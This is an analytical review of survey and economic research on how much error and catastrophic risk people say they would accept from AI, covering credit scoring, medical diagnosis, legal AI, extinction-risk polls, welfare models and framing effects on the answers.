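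If both types of error are equally common, the researchers' simplified version of this measure equals 1 minus the error rate. COMPAS would then be wrong about 32% of the time and Schufa about 19%. To meet a 6% limit, COMPAS would have to cut its errors to roughly a fifth of their present level, and Schufa to about a third.

These limits are strict, but respondents had no reason to be lenient. They were not told what greater accuracy would cost or what would replace the program if it missed the limit. They could also demand fewer errors of both types, whereas a lender who adjusts the cut-off on an existing score usually reduces one type by increasing the other.

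A low error rate can also mean more mistakes than people realise. Out of 1,000 German consumers, about 21 default on a debt within a year. According to Rebitschek and colleagues, respondents would on average accept the program missing one of these people and wrongly flagging 58 of the other 979. The program would then flag 78 people, 74% of them reliable payers. Someone who accepts wrongly flagging 6% of reliable payers might well object to a system that is wrong about three-quarters of the people it flags. Researchers could show respondents both numbers to find out which one they care about.

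### Acceptable errors in medicine

At a Copenhagen hospital, a program for diagnosing knee osteoarthritis misdiagnosed its first patient on the day it went into use. This led the staff to ask how many errors they should accept. For *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?*, Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues (2023) polled radiologists, secretaries and other employees at a morning meeting. On average, the 44 people in the analysis would accept an error rate of 11.3% from human staff and 6.8% from AI. In earlier tests, human readers had been wrong in 10% to 14% of cases and this program in 13%. The staff's limit for humans was close to the actual human error rate, but their limit for AI was about half the program's.

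The averages exclude one person who would accept an 80% error rate from AI and 30% from humans. Including that answer would raise them to about 8.4% for AI and 11.7% for humans, narrowing but not removing the difference. Everyone answered about humans first and AI immediately after, so the question order also encouraged people to compare the two directly.

Patients in a British study cared much more about the error rate and having a second reader than about whether a human or AI read their scans first. Clinton, Foss and Bloomfield (2026), in *The acceptability to patients with macular disease to have retreatment decisions*, asked 181 people, most of them with an eye disease, to rank 13 ways of having their scans read. The options differed in the error rate (5%, 10% or 20%), the speed of the result, whether a human or AI read the scan first, and whether a second reader checked it. The error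 rate and the second reader each accounted for about a third of the differences in people's preferences, and the first reader for 11%. On average, people had almost no preference between a human and an AI first reader. They strongly wanted a second reader, but it mattered little whether that was a human or AI.

The participants were volunteers from a charity's newsletter, and about half of those who started the survey did not finish it. Even so, the result suggests that people care less about whether a machine is involved when they know how accurate it is. By contrast, *Patient Perception of Artificial Intelligence Use in Interpretation of Screening Mammograms* found that 88.9% of patients wanted a radiologist to review an abnormal result from AI, but only 51.3% wanted AI to review an abnormal result from a radiologist. Just 4.4% of the full sample were comfortable with AI reading their mammogram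 alone.

### Do people hold machines to a stricter standard?

The table sets out the studies that asked about humans and machines doing the same job.

| Study | Measure | Human | Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, South Korea | Yearly risk of death that half would accept | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 455,000 |
| Shariff and colleagues, experiment | Share of drivers that the driver or car must outperform | 68% | 79% |
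| Lenskjold and colleagues | Acceptable diagnostic errors | 11.3% | 6.8% |
| Rebitschek and colleagues | Acceptable errors in three types of prediction | No consistent difference | No consistent difference |
| Clinton and colleagues | Preferred first reader of a scan | No clear preference | No clear preference |

People do seem to be stricter with self-driving cars than with human drivers, but this doesn't hold for AI systems in general. The German survey, the largest and most representative of these studies, randomly assigned people to questions about either programs or human experts. Respondents expected programs and experts to make about the same number of errors. People aged 30 and over would accept one or two more errors per 100 from humans, while younger people would accept about four more from programs. Some of Shariff and colleagues' respondents also favoured machines. Nineteen people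 would ride in a self-driving car that drove as badly as the worst 1% of drivers, but only one would ride with a human that bad.

A stricter standard for machines can be reasonable. In *Women's perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography*, a Swedish interview study, women were more forgiving of radiologists than of AI because they felt that making mistakes is human. Two of them also reasoned that a faulty program could repeat its error systematically, whereas a single radiologist would miss only a few cancers in a day. If 100 hospitals use the same program and it can't recognise a certain tumour, all of them will miss it. Radiologists who are wrong equally often are less likely to all miss the same tumours, so a second radiologist has a better chance of catching a colleague's mistake. Lenskjold and colleagues add that regulators usually approve medical programs in a fixed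 form, so the programs cannot learn from their errors.

### Legal advice and judgment

People may also object to AI for reasons that have little to do with how often it is wrong. In *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI*, Kieslich, Morosoli and colleagues (2026) surveyed 488 Germans in June 2025, with quotas for age, gender and education. Participants read a story about a tenant and a landlord who both consult generative AI about their dispute. When they cannot agree, they go to court, where another AI tool handles the case without a human judge. On five-point scales, participants rated the risks in the story as moderately severe (3.02) and likely to affect many people (3.62).

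The survey measured risk acceptance by asking whether the benefits of AI outweighed the risks. The average answer was slightly positive, at 3.29 out of 5 for legal advice and 3.28 for settling the dispute. The ratings were almost identical even though the EU's AI Act counts only the second use as high-risk. The question gave no error rate and did not ask how many wrong decisions would be too many, so the ratings don't show how much risk people would accept.

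Belief that AI is fair was the strongest predictor of acceptance. Each extra point on the five-point fairness scale went with a rise in acceptance of 0.27 points for legal advice and 0.31 for settling disputes. Older people, more right-wing people and people with a medium level of education were more positive about AI giving legal advice, while highly educated people were more positive about AI settling disputes. Acceptance did not clearly vary with how much people knew about AI, how often they used it or how fair they thought German courts were. Together, the predictors explained only about 11% of the variation in answers.

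In their explanations, participants mentioned errors more often than any other risk for both uses, and many valued the time and money that AI could save. Some thought AI would be more neutral than a judge, while others thought a user could manipulate it by telling only one side of the story. Several would accept it for simple disputes or if a lawyer checked the result.

The lack of a human element was the second most common concern about AI settling disputes. Some respondents felt that a program could not show empathy or understand the circumstances of a case, and one wrote that people shouldn't leave such decisions "to chips". Making the AI more accurate would not address that objection. If researchers asked this respondent only for the highest acceptable error rate, the answer would probably be zero. They could then mistake an objection to being judged by a machine for a demand that the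 machine never be wrong.

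## How much catastrophic risk from advanced AI do people say they would accept?

The Survey Assessing Risks from Artificial Intelligence (SARA) 2025 seems to come closer than any other survey to measuring how much catastrophic AI risk the public would tolerate. University of Queensland researchers asked Australians about the risk in numerical terms, even though there is no error rate to count for a catastrophe caused by advanced AI.

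In *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, the psychologist Michael Noetel (2026) reported that 94% of the 933 respondents expected AI systems to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. Eighty percent would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, and a majority would support even a 50-year delay for the same reduction. Half would not accept a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer.

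Noetel paraphrases the questions and does not give their order, and both the wording and the order could have affected the answers. Someone who has just said that AI should be as safe as flying may feel bound to refuse a 1% risk a few questions later. The summary also omits what counted as a catastrophe and over what period the 1% applied. Sampling error is a smaller problem. If the 933 people were a simple random sample, the margin of error would be about 3 percentage points for both the 80% and the half who refused the 1% risk. That is too wide to show whether a majority would refuse it.

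### Where "4,000 times" comes from

According to Noetel, expert assessments put the risk from AI at no less than 4,000 times the risk from commercial flights, and AI experts put it at 30,000 times. The University of Queensland's *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (2026) repeats both figures. Aviation's risk is 1 in 30 million per flight, or about 150 deaths a year, and 4,000 times that is 600,000 deaths a year. Noetel compares this to five Dreamliners crashing every day, which matches that total if each carries about 330 people.

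The 600,000 deaths a year is an average over possible futures, most of which have no catastrophe. Over 75 years, it adds up to 45 million deaths. Noetel cites forecasts that put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at between 2% and 12%. At 2%, a catastrophe would have to kill an average of 2.25 billion people, more than a quarter of humanity, to produce that total.

He does not show the calculation, but the numbers probably come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a forecasting exercise held in 2022. Its participants separately estimated the chance that AI would kill at least 10% of humanity within a five-year period and the chance that it would cause extinction. The table assumes a world population of 8 billion, a period of 75 years, and exactly 10% of humanity killed in any catastrophe short of extinction.

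| | Experienced forecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |
| Chance of a lesser catastrophe by 2100 | 1.75% | 9% |
| Expected deaths by 2100 | 44 million | 312 million |
| Expected deaths per year | 590,000 | 4.2 million |
| Multiple of aviation's 150 deaths | about 3,900 | about 28,000 |

Both multiples are close to the published ones, so the reconstruction is probably right or nearly so. About two-thirds of the expected deaths in the forecasts come from the 0.38% chance of extinction, which nobody can check against a track record. But the multiple would still be about 2,200 if the chance of extinction were 0.1% and the total chance of catastrophe stayed the same.

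The aviation side of the comparison is weaker. Respondents chose aviation as a standard, and Noetel translated that into 150 deaths a year, but other translations are just as reasonable. Someone who takes ten flights a year has a 1 in 3 million chance of dying in a crash that year. If AI exposed everyone in the world to that risk, it would kill about 2,700 people a year, and the forecasters' estimate is about 220 times that. Respondents may instead have meant that each use of AI should be as safe as a flight, which carries a 1 in 30 million risk of death. If a billion people used AI once a day at that risk, about 12,000 would die each year, and the forecasters' estimate is about 50 times that.

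Many respondents probably had no number in mind. To them, "as safe as flying" could mean licensed operators, independent inspections and a public investigation after every crash. Nine in ten respondents said that safeguards such as mandatory testing, audits and incident reporting would increase their trust in AI, which fits this reading. The 94% is good evidence that Australians want AI to be very safe, but it doesn't show what level of risk they would accept, because respondents never gave a limit on the probability scale that the forecasters used.

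Respondents' other answers also don't fit a limit of 150 deaths a year. If everyone answered both questions, and everyone who did not refuse the 1% risk accepted it, then at least 44% of respondents both wanted aviation-level safety and accepted a 1% chance of catastrophe. Even if the catastrophe killed only a tenth of humanity, a 1% chance of it would mean 8 million expected deaths, about 700 times as many as aviation would cause in 75 years. These people may still have been consistent, because the 1% question offered enormous benefits and the aviation question, as Noetel describes it, offered none.

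### Waiting ten years, or fifty

The delay question gives respondents probabilities, so nobody has to translate a comparison into a number, but it still doesn't show the most risk they would accept. Someone who wants to ban advanced AI forever would support a ten-year delay, and so might someone who would accept a 5% risk but prefers a smaller one. The 80% who supported the delay therefore didn't necessarily find a 5% risk unacceptable or a 0.5% risk acceptable.

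The survey shows that most people would give up some of AI's benefits, or at least postpone them, for a large reduction in risk. Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on the size of the catastrophe. If it means extinction, lowering the risk by 4.5 percentage points saves 360 million lives on average. For a ten-year delay to cause as many deaths as it prevented, AI would have to be able to prevent 36 million deaths a year as soon as it arrived, or about 60% of all deaths worldwide. If the catastrophe would kill a tenth of humanity, preventing 3.6 million deaths a year would be enough, which is much easier to imagine. Counting future generations would strengthen the case for waiting if the catastrophe is extinction.

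The majority for a 50-year delay is more surprising. Suppose advanced AI would add 20 years to the life of anyone alive when it arrived. Someone with 40 years left to live could then expect 0.95 × 60 = 57 years if developers went ahead now at a 5% risk. Waiting ten years, with the risk down to 0.5%, would raise that to 0.995 × 60 = 59.7 years, provided they lived through the wait. With a 50-year delay, they would die before the benefits arrived and get only 40 years.

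People who support the longer delay may care about what happens after their own deaths, or expect little from AI. They may also have overlooked what people would lose by waiting, since the question, as Noetel describes it, included what a delay would achieve but not those losses. Respondents to his survey generally leaned towards caution when a question had two sides. 74% worried more about too little regulation and 26% about too much, and 72% wanted the government to put managing risks ahead of driving innovation.

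### A 1% risk for 20 more years

Unlike the delay question, the question about climate change and longer lives includes a stated benefit and the option to refuse the risk. Its answers can also be compared directly with the forecasts, without using aviation as a benchmark. Half of respondents would refuse a 1% chance of catastrophe even for benefits far larger than anyone can promise, while the lowest forecast that Noetel cites is a 2% chance by 2100. If respondents and forecasters had a similar catastrophe and period in mind, this comparison supports his conclusion better than the 4,000-fold gap does.

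Refusing is not the way to live longest. Suppose again that a respondent has 40 years left, and that the catastrophe would kill them immediately. If they refuse, they can expect 40 years. If they accept, they can expect

0.99 × 60 = 59.4 years

By refusing, they give up 19.4 years on average. Someone with 40 years left who cared only about their own expected lifespan would accept a risk of up to one in three, since a two-thirds chance of living 60 more years gives an expected 40 years. A younger person with 70 years left has more to lose and proportionally less to gain, but would still accept a risk of up to about 22%.

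Some respondents probably didn't believe the offer, like the Swedes who doubted that a phone app could halve accidents. If they doubted only the benefit, accepting would still give the longer expected life unless the chance of getting the extra 20 years was below about 2%. But moderate doubts about both the risk and the benefit can make refusing give the longer expected life. If a respondent thinks the real risk is 10% and the chance of the benefit is 20%, accepting gives them an expected 0.9 × 44 = 39.6 years, slightly less than the 40 years from refusing. Such doubts would not be surprising, since only 23% of respondents trusted technology companies to ensure that AI is safe.

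Others may have been thinking of people besides themselves. Concern for future people might explain a refusal if the catastrophe is extinction, but concern for everyone now alive doesn't, because they would get the extra years too. For 8 billion people who each have 40 years left, the gamble adds about 155 billion years of life on average. A 1% chance of extinction outweighs that gain if humanity would otherwise last more than about 1,900 years at its present size.

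This argument assumes that only the present generation lives longer. If everyone born later also lived to 100 instead of 80, and the number of births stayed the same, the future would contain 25% more years of life, which would far outweigh a 1% chance of losing that future. A person who cares about future generations would then have a reason to refuse only if the same benefits might come later at a lower risk. It seems quite likely that some respondents thought this, given how many supported a delay. As Noetel describes the question, refusing could mean either "never" or "not yet".

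Some people may object to the gamble itself because they think nobody is entitled to stake the lives of people who haven't agreed to it, whatever the odds. Someone who holds this view strictly would refuse a risk of 0.001% as firmly as 1%, so no survey could find a level of risk they would accept. Few people can hold it that strictly, since planes and power stations also impose small risks on bystanders. A less principled reason to refuse the gamble is that 20 more years may not appeal to someone who imagines spending them in poor health.

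A second question could help separate these reasons by offering the same 20 years for a 1% risk that falls only on the respondent. People who accept that but refuse the shared risk are probably concerned about other people or whether those people consent. People who refuse both may doubt the offer or dislike risking their lives.

### What economists' models would allow

Economists have instead assumed what people value and worked out how much risk they should accept. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, considers a planner who wants to maximise everyone's welfare and must decide whether faster economic growth is worth a chance of extinction.

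The answer depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, which economists measure by risk aversion. At a risk aversion of 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's welfare. Above 1, welfare has a ceiling. Jones assumes that a year of life for an average American is worth six times what they consume in a year (about $250,000 compared with $40,000). With a risk aversion of 2, the average American is then at six-sevenths of the ceiling, so even infinite wealth would raise their welfare by only a sixth.

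In his simplest model, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of extinction for each year that society uses it. A year of life is initially worth 6 years of consumption, and this value rises as people get richer. Society should stop using AI when the value reaches the growth rate divided by the yearly risk, which is 10. At a risk aversion of 1, this happens only after consumption has grown 55-fold, which takes 40 years and involves about a one in three chance of extinction. At a risk aversion of 2, consumption has to grow by only 57%, which takes four and a half years and involves a 4% risk. If the yearly risk is 2%, society should stop immediately in both cases, because the threshold falls to 5, which is below the initial value of 6.

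Jones then considers a single gamble, which is closer to the Queensland question. Either everyone dies when AI arrives, or growth rises permanently from 2% to 10% a year. The table shows the highest extinction risk the planner would accept. Life expectancy in the model is 100 years without AI.

| Risk aversion | Faster growth | Infinite consumption at once | Faster growth and a life expectancy of 200 |
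|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

For example, at a risk aversion of 2, total welfare is 325 units without AI and about 342 with faster growth. The gamble is worth taking if the chance of survival is more than 325/342, or about 95%.

Longer lives raise the limit much more than wealth does, because the ceiling doesn't apply to them. The Australian respondents were offered 20 extra years rather than 100. If life expectancy rises from 100 to 120 years with no extra growth, the same formula gives a limit of about 8.5%, whether risk aversion is 2 or 3. Jones's planner would therefore take the gamble that half of the Australians refused. But the planner treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person has a 10% chance of dying either way. Jones acknowledges that many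 people see these risks differently and that their limits could be lower.

Growiec and Prettner (2026) arrive at a much stricter limit in *The Economics of p(doom)*. ("P(doom)" usually means the probability that AI causes human extinction.) Their baseline assumes a risk aversion of 1.5, a planner who discounts future welfare by 3% a year, and AI that raises annual growth from 1.75% to 30%. The planner would accept an immediate risk of extinction only if it was below 0.28%. The limit is 45% if risk aversion is 1, and about 1 in 87,000 if it is 2.

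If AI were certain to cause extinction on a known date, the baseline planner would build it only if that date was at least 196 years after AI took control of major decisions. If the yearly risk kept rising as people got richer, the planner would never build it.

The 0.28% limit depends on an implausible assumption about the value of life, so it supports refusing a 1% risk less strongly than it appears to. Growiec and Prettner measure consumption as a multiple of the minimum needed to survive. Their results imply that present consumption is about 47,000 times that minimum, which looks like a yearly income in dollars with the minimum set at one dollar. This makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with 6 in Jones's model. If present consumption were 16 times the minimum, a year of life would be worth 6 years of consumption, and the same formula would give a limit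 of about 16%.

So the two models disagree mainly because they value life differently, and a plausible value of life gives limits well above 1% at a risk aversion of 1.5. Growiec and Prettner suggest why the public might be stricter than either planner. People may accept more risk of their own death than of humanity's because their children would normally survive them, which extinction would prevent. Neither model's headline limit includes this preference, so a public that holds it isn't making a mistake when it refuses a risk that the planner would take.

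A planner who accepts some risk might still pay a lot to reduce it. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) points out that the United States in effect gave up about 4% of its yearly output during the Covid-19 pandemic to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. This is rare revealed-preference evidence about a danger to a whole society, although governments made many of the choices and the disease was already killing people. American policymakers typically value a statistical life at $10 million, which makes avoiding a 1% risk of death worth $100,000 per person. Jones finds that spending at least 1% of national output a year on reducing AI risk is justified in most of the scenarios he considers, even when he gives no weight to future generations.

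### What ordinary polls can add

Most polls about AI and extinction measure risk perception. In October 2025 the Australian polling company Roy Morgan found that 25% of Australians thought AI presented a risk of human extinction within two decades, up from 20% in 2023. People could agree with that statement whether they put the chance at one in a million or one in two. In a June 2026 poll by The Argument, an American magazine, 27% of respondents agreed with a stronger claim, that extinction was likely. Even that result gives little information about how low the risk would have to be for them to accept advanced AI.

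Polls about AI policy come closer to measuring the most risk people would accept, but they don't put a number on it. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, reported in October 2025 that 64% of American adults thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. "Proven safe", like "as safe as flying", can mean different levels of risk to different people. One respondent might accept a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster and another might accept no risk at all, and the poll would include both in the 64%.

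Polls that ask people to weigh risks against benefits are useful for tracking changes over time. Xinhua's *Majority of Australians believe AI risks outweigh benefits* (2026) reports that 65% of Australians held this view in a Lowy Institute survey published in November 2026, up from 52% in 2024. A risk limit measured in 2025 could therefore be out of date. But the poll can't show whether people's tolerance fell or their view of the risks and benefits changed.

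The level of opposition is also harder to measure than its direction. The Lowy Institute's figure was 64% in March 2026. A month earlier, the Safe AI Campaign's *Australian attitudes towards AI regulation* (2026) put the share of Australians who thought the risks outweighed the benefits at 46%. Public opinion is unlikely to have moved 18 points in a month, so most of the difference probably comes from the questions or the samples. The available answers made a large difference in the campaign's own results. Most respondents preferred "balanced" regulation when they could choose it, but 69% chose strict rules when they could not. The Queensland survey's figures on regulation, 74% and 26%, add up to 100%, which suggests that its respondents had no middle option either.

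## Which changes in the question change the answer?

The Safe AI Campaign's result depended on whether people could choose "balanced" regulation. Many other details of a question can change the answers, but a change is a framing effect only if the facts stayed the same. For example, people who are offered longer lives in return for a risk have good reason to accept more risk than people who are offered nothing. But someone who would accept a 1% chance of disaster should also accept a 1 in 100 chance, because the two are the same.

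### Percentages, odds and familiar risks

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 forecasting tournament, also asked several hundred members of the public online how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 2%, between the estimates of the tournament's experienced forecasters and its AI experts. The institute's research director, Ezra Karger, described the results to Rodriguez and Harris (2024) in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*.

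The institute then went back to the same people with a list of eight or ten events of known probability, ranging from a coin landing tails to a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). This time they had to fill in the X in "a 1 in X chance". The median fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million, a factor of 600,000. For extinction from any cause, it fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million.

A shift this large can reverse a comparison with flying. For a population of 8 billion over 75 years, a 2% chance of extinction means about 2.1 million expected deaths a year, or 14,000 times the 150 that Noetel attributes to aviation. A 1 in 30 million chance means fewer than four expected deaths a year, about a fortieth of aviation's total. So the same people seem to believe that AI is either vastly more dangerous than flying or much safer, depending on which answer is used.

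The experiment doesn't show what caused the shift, because the institute introduced the odds format and the list of rare events together. Respondents may also have taken the list as a hint that their first answer was too high. In a follow-up, the institute removed the least likely events from the list, and several people chose the lowest number that remained. Karger thinks they may have been bad at judging small probabilities, or may just have wanted to say that the risk was very low. Researchers could separate the effects of the format and the list by randomly assigning respondents to four groups, which would answer in either percentages or odds, with or without the list.

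The second answer is not necessarily the accurate one, but percentages may push people's answers up. Karger recalls that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, told an interviewer that she had to be an optimist about AI and then put the chance of extinction at about 15%. As of September 2024, the institute had not tried the list on experienced forecasters or experts. They are more used to probabilities, so the list would probably affect them less. But if it lowered the forecasters' estimates by a factor of even 1,000, Noetel's 4,000-fold gap would shrink to about fourfold.

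Odds can also confuse people. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) warns that readers may think 1 in 700 is a bigger risk than 1 in 500, because 700 is the bigger number. A survey respondent who wanted a strict limit on risk could therefore choose a loose one by mistake, unless every option had the same denominator.

### Words, numbers and sliders

The research group Rethink Priorities also got conflicting results when it asked for answers in words and in percentages. In one survey of Americans, it estimated that 66% of the public thought AI was "not at all likely" to cause extinction. In June 2023 it asked 2,407 adults for a percentage instead. The average answer was 26% and the median was 15%, although the most common answer was about 1% and an estimated 13% of the public would answer exactly zero.

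If both results hold for the same public, at least 16% of Americans would call extinction "not at all likely" and also give it a chance of 15% or more, since 66% and 50% add up to 116%. However, different people answered the two surveys. The June survey also showed respondents a public statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, which may have made the danger seem more real. So we can't tell from these results how much of the difference came from the scale.

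Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, point out that people mean different things by the same words for probability. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, ran an experiment with 1,202 people using an official scheme that assigns a range of numbers to each phrase. People's interpretations fitted the scheme better when they saw numbers, alone or beside the words, than when they saw words alone. Neither study was about AI, but both suggest that a limit such as "very unlikely" would be too vague to use.

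People may be more likely to call AI an extinction risk when the question mentions it. Rethink Priorities (2024) asked 1,452 British adults to list the three most likely causes of human extinction in the next 100 years, without suggesting any, and estimated that 9% of the public would name AI. When Roy Morgan asked Australians about AI directly, 25% said it presented a risk of extinction within two decades. The countries and questions differ, and a person could consider AI a real danger without putting it in the top three. Still, some of the 25% had probably not been thinking about the risk until the pollster raised it.

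With sliders, the marker's starting position can also affect the answer. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues, 2024) reports an October 2023 survey of AI researchers and registered American voters about 18 risks, from loss of privacy to extinction. Respondents used one slider to rate each risk's likelihood over the next decade or two and another to rate its impact. Voters rated the risks as more likely and more damaging than the researchers did, and were keener to slow AI down. Both groups considered existential risks less likely than economic or ethical ones but more damaging.

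Every slider started at zero, which could have lowered the answers, but the likelihood slider moved in steps of 1%, so anyone who thought a risk was tiny but real had to choose at least 1%, which is 300,000 times higher than 1 in 30 million. Gruetzemacher and colleagues didn't vary the starting point, so nobody can tell how much it affected the answers. Comparing voters with researchers is safer than relying on either group's average, because both groups used the same sliders.

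The questions also differed in how much they helped people imagine the outcome. The question about the collapse of civilisation described people losing control of an automated food supply and starving, whereas the question about extinction gave no example. If respondents find an outcome more believable when they can picture how it would happen, the example would make collapse seem more likely relative to extinction.

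### Lives saved and lives lost

In the best-known framing experiment, from 1981, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to imagine a disease outbreak that would kill 600 Americans and to choose between two programmes. One group read that the first programme would save 200 people, while the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. The other group read about the same programmes in terms of deaths. Under the first programme, 400 people would die, while under the second there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would.

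Expected deaths are 400 in every case, but 72% of the first group chose the certain outcome, compared with 22% of the second. In *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, a review of research on large disasters, Rheinberger and Treich (2016) report that dozens of later studies confirmed the effect. In one of them, Druckman found that 68% chose the certain outcome when he described lives saved, 23% when he described deaths, and 43% when he mentioned both.

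A survey about AI could describe the same risk as a 1% chance of catastrophe or a 99% chance of avoiding one. The wording might shift answers less than it does in the disease problem, where people choose between a certain outcome and a gamble. Druckman's experiment suggests an easy precaution, which is to state both chances in the same question. The result falls between those from the two separate wordings and isn't necessarily people's true preference, but the researcher avoids favoring either wording.

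There is little direct evidence from questions about AI. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) includes a survey in which 15 people scored how harmful chatbot exchanges were, from 1 to 100. For two of the exchanges, they also scored a second version with the same meaning. Average scores differed clearly for one pair (p = 0.025) but not for the other, and two people (about 13%) changed their score by 15 points or more. This shows that some people give unstable answers about AI, but the sample is far too small to estimate how many.

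### Benefits, victims and consent

Other changes to a question alter the trade-off that respondents are judging. Naming the benefits of AI can do this, because respondents may not have thought of a cure for a disease or a longer life until the survey mentions it. There seem to be no experiments on advanced AI that name the benefits to one random group and omit them for another. The Queensland survey can't isolate the effect of naming benefits, because its questions with and without them also asked for different things.

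However, there is no neutral amount of benefit to mention. *Surveys Considered Harmful?* (2024) notes that a survey can frame its subject as a simple trade-off between benefits and risks, leaving out everything else that matters to people. For example, a person who objects to a few companies making the decision could not say so. One solution is to ask for the limit at several levels of benefit and publish all the answers, along with people's reasons for refusing.

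In the German driving survey, people placed the car in much the same way regardless of who bore the risk. Bonnefon and colleagues' results suggest that it may matter more whether a survey asks what society should allow or what respondents would choose for themselves. Both studies are about cars, and neither covered a danger that respondents would share with everyone else.

The evidence on imposed risks is also indirect. Starr's comparison of chosen and imposed risks was fragile, and the 1978 survey gave it little support. Rheinberger and Treich compare two later choice experiments. People were especially averse to large accidents in the one about nuclear power, but not in the one about roads. The reviewers point out that people have little control over a nuclear accident and a lot over their driving. But the difference could also come from dread of radiation or from the size of the accidents,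 since the nuclear study involved accidents that would kill 4,000 to 20,000 people and the road study involved one to six deaths a year. A better experiment would describe the same AI system and the same risk to everyone, and vary only whether people had voted to allow it.

### One disaster or many accidents

Many government agencies give extra weight to accidents that kill many people at once because they assume the public wants this. Raising the death toll to a power above 1 has the same effect. To test the assumption, researchers hold expected deaths constant and change how much the death toll can vary. For example, they can compare 100 deaths in separate accidents with a 1 in 10 chance of a single accident that kills 1,000. Rheinberger and Treich call a preference for the risk with the less variable death toll, here the separate accidents, "catastrophe aversion" and the opposite preference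 "catastrophe acceptance".

Of 19 results from surveys about life and death, only three show catastrophe aversion, while 13 show catastrophe acceptance and three are mixed. In one survey, 222 people considered whether 25 to 30 deaths in a single accident on the London Underground would be worse than the same number in separate accidents. Only 20% thought the single accident was worse, and 67% thought the separate accidents were. In a Swedish survey about traffic, the public preferred to prevent frequent accidents with one death each, but public administrators were evenly divided.

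Rheinberger (2010), in *Experimental Evidence Against the Paradigm of Mortality Risk Aversion*, tested laypeople and hazard experts on accidents with 1 to 100 possible deaths and found no extra aversion to the larger ones in either group. In his choice experiment on road accidents, raising the number of deaths to the power of 0.84 best fitted people's answers. An accident that killed six people would count as much as about four and a half accidents that killed one person each (6^0.84 ≈ 4.5).

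The count of 13 to three overstates how comfortable people are with disasters, because several of the experiments also tested something else. In one, 53 people divided a limited supply of serum among 100 islanders. They could give everyone the same dose, leaving each islander with a 10% chance of dying, or give it all to half of them, leaving 50 with a 5% chance and 50 with a 15% chance. Both options mean ten expected deaths, and all but one participant chose the equal doses. This counts as catastrophe acceptance because equal doses make the death toll slightly more variable. But the participants were surely trying to be fair, and people's choices almost perfectly matched the option they considered fairer.

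In other experiments, the alternative to a possible disaster was certain death for some people. People who chose the gamble may have been reluctant to doom anyone, as in the disease problem, so their choices may be weak evidence of how they view large accidents. The results also conflict. In a 1982 study, 100 of 118 people would sacrifice one person for certain to save 99 others rather than give each of the 100 a 1 in 100 chance of dying. In a later replication, 42 of 53 preferred to let everyone take the chance.

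The London and road studies avoid both problems but still found no extra weight on large accidents. One explanation is "psychophysical numbing", which means that each additional death affects people less as the total grows. A disaster that kills 1,000 people may feel less than ten times as bad as one that kills 100. If this is why the power is below 1, people have failed to respond to the numbers (a lack of scope sensitivity) rather than decided that large disasters matter less per death.

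Whatever the explanation, these results are a poor guide to AI catastrophes, because most of the studies involved fewer than 1,000 people at risk. The largest case on the list comes from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who compared 200 certain deaths with a one in a million chance of 200 million deaths, which would still leave most of humanity alive. Rheinberger and Treich count it as evidence of acceptance, although Sunstein would give the larger disaster priority.

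People may also judge responsibility for AI disasters differently. Rheinberger's participants thought the authorities should answer for many small accidents, but they excused rare large ones as chance events. People might be less forgiving of a disaster caused by a system that a company had chosen to build despite warnings. Researchers should therefore ask directly about the size of an AI disaster instead of assuming any particular power.

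### Hearing the case for worry

In March 2026, about 180 people attended a book talk at Harvard by Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who argues that building superhuman AI would kill everyone. The moderator presented counterarguments. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, the organisers asked the audience the same questions before and after the talk. Among the 89 people whose before and after answers they could match, the average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and agreement that the risk should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%.

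How much people changed their estimates depended on how much they already knew. The 15 who had heard a little about the topic raised their estimates by 12 points on average, and none lowered theirs. Those who had heard a great deal changed theirs by 3 points. Among ten self-described experts, eight kept the same estimate and two lowered theirs.

These levels don't represent public opinion, since the respondents had chosen to attend a talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In 2023, AI researchers gave a median answer of 5% to a similar question. The Harvard version also included the assumption that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded", which could also have raised the estimates. The change after the talk is more informative, but there was no comparison group, and people may have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker. The answer options were also coarse: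 the lowest was "under 5%", so people who put the risk at 4% or at 1 in 30 million would have ticked the same box.

The harm a message describes affects how willing people say they are to act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala et al., 2025) tested 18 messages about AI on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, with three messages on each of six themes: children, jobs, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Respondents repeatedly picked, from sets of four, the messages most and least likely to make them do something, such as sign a petition. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and messages about existential risk did worst.

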